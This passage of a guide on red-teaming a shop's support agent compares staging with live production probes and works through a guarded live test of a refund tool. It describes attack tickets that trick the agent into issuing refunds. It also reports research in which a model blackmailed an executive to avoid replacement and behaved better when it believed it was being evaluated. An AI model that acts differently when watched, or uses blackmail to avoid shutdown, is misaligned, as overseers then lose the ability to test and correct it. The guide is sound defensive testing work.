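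| "Never attack production" | No live tests at all | Custom |

None of this legally binds the shop, but a company can make the advice an internal requirement. Microsoft suggests requiring developers to submit red-teaming results to the security team before an agent moves from staging to production. Agents that can make financial transactions would get more exhaustive tests than an internal question-and-answer agent. A customer's contract could impose the same condition.

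The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 34* says that government agencies should keep a staging environment that mirrors production and measure an AI system's performance there. This general guidance supports having a copy of the live system, but it doesn't settle whether to run attacks on the copy or on the live system.

It makes sense for the shop to start testing in staging, because early probes are the most numerous and the least predictable, but that is not a reason to test only in staging.

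### What a staging test can miss

Some faults exist only in production. The security firm SRLabs reviewed a company's AI assistant that anyone on the internet could reach, and found its web software running in debug mode, a developer setting that can reveal internal details. SRLabs' *AI Security* describes a path from debug mode to administrative credentials, and then to the identity tokens the assistant held, without attacking the model. Debug mode is often left on deliberately in staging, so a tester who saw it there might have ignored it. SRLabs presents this as a single case and does not say how common the fault is. The review was also unsolicited, so it is not a precedent for permission.

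Permissions are also likely to differ between staging and production. SRLabs gives the example of an assistant that needs to read the user's ticket and search public help pages, but can also read every customer's tickets and call the user-administration service. An engineer building a staging copy from the design documents would probably grant only the two permissions it needs, so the copy would resist attacks that succeed in production.

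Even a staging copy that starts out identical to production will drift. If someone raises the refund limit in production on a Friday and forgets staging, Monday's test will use the old limit. The shop can compute a hash of each environment's instructions, model version, tool definitions and permissions, leaving out the credentials and addresses that should differ. If the hashes don't match, the testers should find out why before they start.

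Data and timing are harder to copy. agent.ceo's *How to Safely Test AI Agents in Production* notes that an agent in staging has an empty inbox, an invented task queue and no other agents competing for the same resources. The company sells agent software and offers no measurements, but its argument is plausible. A stub usually answers at once and in the expected format, while the real courier's service may time out after accepting an address change, which could lead the agent to submit the change again.

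Staging also tests very little of the shop's own response. The alert may go to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends, or the person who knows how to switch off the agent may be on holiday. SRLabs asks its clients who has the authority to stop an agent and whether anyone has ever used the procedure. The shop can rehearse the procedure in staging, but only a live exercise shows whether the production switch works and how many customer tickets it interrupts.

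Finally, models may behave differently when they classify a situation as a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from evaluations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

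A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if recognition changes what the model does. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 controlled the email of a fictional company and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in an evaluation. The experiment did not assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. A model's statements are also imperfect evidence of what drove its behaviour.

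Both studies used models now more than a year old, and neither tested prompt injection. They show that the effect can be large, but they are weak evidence of how large it is in a current support agent. The direction of the effect can also vary, since in Anthropic's rebuilt 2026 incidents, models took some harmful actions only after saying the environment was simulated.

If the agent suspects a test in a share *r* of staging runs, and attacks succeed at rate *a* in those runs and rate *b* in the others, the measured success rate is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*. For example, if the shop measures 2%, and the agent was suspicious in half the runs and resisted every attack in them, the rate in the other half was 4%.

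A few live probes would not correct this estimate. An agent may still recognise an odd ticket as a test when everything around it is real, and ten live runs without a success would still leave an upper bound of about 26% on the success rate. Live probes are better for checking what a few attempts can settle, such as whether a fix is in production, whether its permissions match and whether an alert reaches someone.

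### Live testing in European finance

Banks have a stronger reason to test production, because regulators want to know whether the whole organisation can withstand an attack. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by their authorities to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate attackers who might plausibly target the firm. Article 26 requires the test to run on the live production systems behind several or all of the firm's critical or important functions, normally at least every three years.

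A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, manages the risks and can suspend it. The firm's defenders don't know about it, so the test also shows whether they notice the intruders. The authorities validate the scope, and external testers need proven expertise and professional indemnity insurance. Under Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. Testers must not deliberately interrupt critical functions, and the clean-up includes removing their tools and reporting the accounts they compromised.

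DORA requires these tests in addition to a broader programme that can include vulnerability scans, source code reviews and scenario-based tests. A bank has many chances to find ordinary faults before the live exercise, so the finance rule is compatible with starting in staging, though it contradicts the advice never to attack production.

Several of the safeguards suit an agent. The shop can appoint a control team of two or three people, require any team it hires to be insured, and write the restoration plan in advance. A weaker form of secrecy is also useful, in which the shop tells support staff that a test will happen some time this month but not the hour, as long as a supervisor knows.

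The main difference is that the agent, not the tester, takes the harmful step. Software therefore has to enforce any ban on interrupting the service or touching other customers' records.

A 12-week covert campaign would also be excessive for a support desk, because the shop has no round-the-clock security centre and every successful run could affect a customer. SRLabs already offers DORA-style tests in which an AI system is the target or the route of attack, so banks may soon produce better evidence on how such tests work with agents.

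### Four steps towards a live probe

The shop should move towards production in four steps, with a condition for leaving each one:

| Step | What can happen outside the shop | What must hold before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Stubs | The model provider receives probes | Isolation checks pass, every planned scenario has a result, and each fixed scenario has 25 new runs without a success |
| Vendor test accounts | Practice refunds, and email to the testers' mailboxes | The vendors' records match the harness log, and staff have reversed each kind of change once |
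| Shadow mode | The provider receives real tickets a second time | No action got past the block in a week, and the fixes don't hold up more honest refunds than staff can handle |
| Live probes | Real actions on accounts and records the testers own | Clean-up is complete before anyone sends another batch |

The shop should not average the conditions. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a release score built from four ratings out of 100, for behaviour, context, compliance and governance. The score is a geometric mean, which penalises a weak rating more than an ordinary average does. Ratings of 90, 90, 90 and 40 give 73 instead of 78. A geometric mean could still hide a serious fault, so a critical failure caps the score below the level needed for release. Missing evidence also blocks release. Bousetouane works for the company behind the scoring tool, but the shop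 can adopt the principle without the score. If one scenario still leaks customers' details, the shop should not move to production, however well the other thirty-nine went.

The shop can use vendor test accounts to test a fix without the model. OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending crafted tool calls directly to the layer that checks permissions. For example, if the shop's application should hold refunds on delivered orders until staff approve them, an engineer can submit such a refund directly and see whether the application holds it. One attempt is strong evidence because no model is involved.

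In shadow mode, a second copy of the agent receives real tickets while software blocks every action that would change anything. The production agent or staff answer the customers, and the shop compares their answers with what the shadow agent tried to do. SafeClaw's *How to Set Up a Staging Environment for AI Agents* describes a similar simulation mode, in which a program checks each proposed action against the operator's rules and logs the result without carrying out the action.

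The application has to enforce the block, which must cover more than refunds and email. A tool that opens web pages can leak data in the addresses it requests, so the shadow agent should not have open web access. The shadow agent also needs separate memory. When it reads real orders, it sends their details to the provider again, so the shop should settle the privacy terms first and keep the logs only for a short time.

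A shadow run becomes less realistic after the first blocked action. If the agent tries to issue a refund, for example, the application has to return an invented result, and what the agent does next depends on that result. The first attempted action is therefore the most useful part of the record. At 51 cents a run, a shadow test on 200 tickets a day for a week would cost $714.

Testers can also send attack tickets through shadow mode, aimed at records they own. This tests the agent with its production permissions but without access to money or mailboxes. That will be enough for many organizations. A live probe is worth the extra risk only if testers are still unsure about something that shadow mode leaves out, such as the real refund path or how staff handle its alerts.

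Live probes should retest faults that the shop has found in staging and already fixed. They should not search for new faults, because nobody can prepare to clean up an effect they don't know about. Live probes should never use tools that delete records or send messages to strangers.

The shop also has to notify everyone whose systems the test may affect beforehand. Japan AISI advises telling them the test's content, schedule and likely impact, and agreeing on criteria for stopping and a chain of people to call. It also warns that a real attack may happen during the test. Each probe therefore needs an identifier that lets the engineer tell it from a real attack within seconds.

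The same guide suggests temporarily suppressing alerts that the test would set off. That makes sense for a noisy scan, but here the shop wants to know whether the alerts work, so the control team should leave them on. The team should also make sure that nobody mistakes a genuine alarm for part of the test.

### A live probe of the refund tool

Suppose the late-parcel ticket got the agent to call the refund tool in 15 of 25 staging runs by claiming that a delivered parcel had never arrived. The shop has since added the hold on delivered orders and now wants to know whether the hold works in production and whether anyone reacts to the alert.

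The testers first remove the ticket's request for ten customers' details, because sending it live could expose real people. They run the shortened ticket 25 times in staging, where the agent again calls the refund tool in 15 runs and the application holds every refund. The testers can check the hold on the live system only if the agent calls the refund tool there. At the staging rate, three live tickets have a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of producing at least one call.

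**Approval.** Two weeks before the test, the manager signs an addendum to the rules of engagement that allows three tickets, three orders and a maximum loss of $30. The testers give the model provider the date and their safety identifiers. They also ask the payment company for written consent, because some payment companies forbid such tests. Stripe, for example, tells customers not to use real card details for testing in live mode. If the payment company refuses, the shop stops at shadow mode.

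**Records.** A tester opens an ordinary customer account, buys three $10 mugs in separate orders and waits for them to arrive. Real purchases keep the stock counts and financial records correct. Each order is marked as a test in an internal field that the agent can't read, since a visible label such as "security test" might change the agent's behaviour.

**Limits.** The engineer adds a guard that applies only to tickets from the tester's account. It lets the agent receive only marked orders, allows email only to the tester's mailbox and rejects any refund above $10. The guard expires at noon, and the test account is locked at the same moment so that it can't send an unguarded ticket. The refund limit applies after the hold, so it doesn't affect whether the hold works.

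The control team picks Tuesday from 10:00 to 11:00, when no software release is due, and assigns one engineer only to watch. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists alert, approval and takeover channels among an agent's basic components. The engineer tries all three at 9:30. The takeover switch must close the test conversation and pass it to staff, and a second switch must stop the whole agent. A tester also sends a harmless question about one of the mugs to confirm that the agent is working normally.

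The first ticket goes in at 10:00. The agent looks up the order and calls the refund tool. The application holds the refund, and the alert reaches the support desk within a minute. An employee who doesn't know what time the test is checks the courier's record and declines the refund, so the hold and the employee's check have each worked once.

The second ticket, at 10:12, gives the tester's surname but no order number, as is common with customer tickets, so the agent searches by surname. Production returns the tester's three orders and one order from each of three real customers with the same surname. The customers' orders have no marker, so the guard withholds the result from the model and raises an alarm.

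The engineer should stop the test at that point. No money has moved and no stranger's details have reached the model, but the agent will next choose from a list that includes other people's orders. If the run continued and the agent picked the wrong one, the next call could refund a real customer's order, and the application might act faster than a person can read the log. The stop rule therefore has to apply to the lookup, before the refund call.

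The engineer closes the conversation, passes the ticket to staff and cancels the third probe. The log keeps the three real customers' order numbers but none of their other details. The manager and the person responsible for privacy hear about it the same morning and decide whether it needs reporting, because the application retrieved the records even though nobody read them.

**Clean-up.** The testers close both tickets, cancel any pending refund, and remove notes and scheduled follow-ups. They search the agent's memory for anything written during the two conversations. The engineer confirms that the guard has expired, replaces the credentials used in the test, and compares the log with the agreed scope. AWS recommends the last two steps after every assessment. The next day, a tester sends an ordinary ticket from another account to see whether the agent behaves as it did before the test.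 At the end of the month, someone checks the payment company's records for a late refund.

The report should say that the hold worked in one live attempt, that the control team stopped the second and that nobody sent the third. Two probes are far too few to estimate a success rate. The shop takes the surname search back to staging as a new scenario. All fifty invented customers there have different surnames, so the shop gives several of them the same surname before it runs the ticket again.
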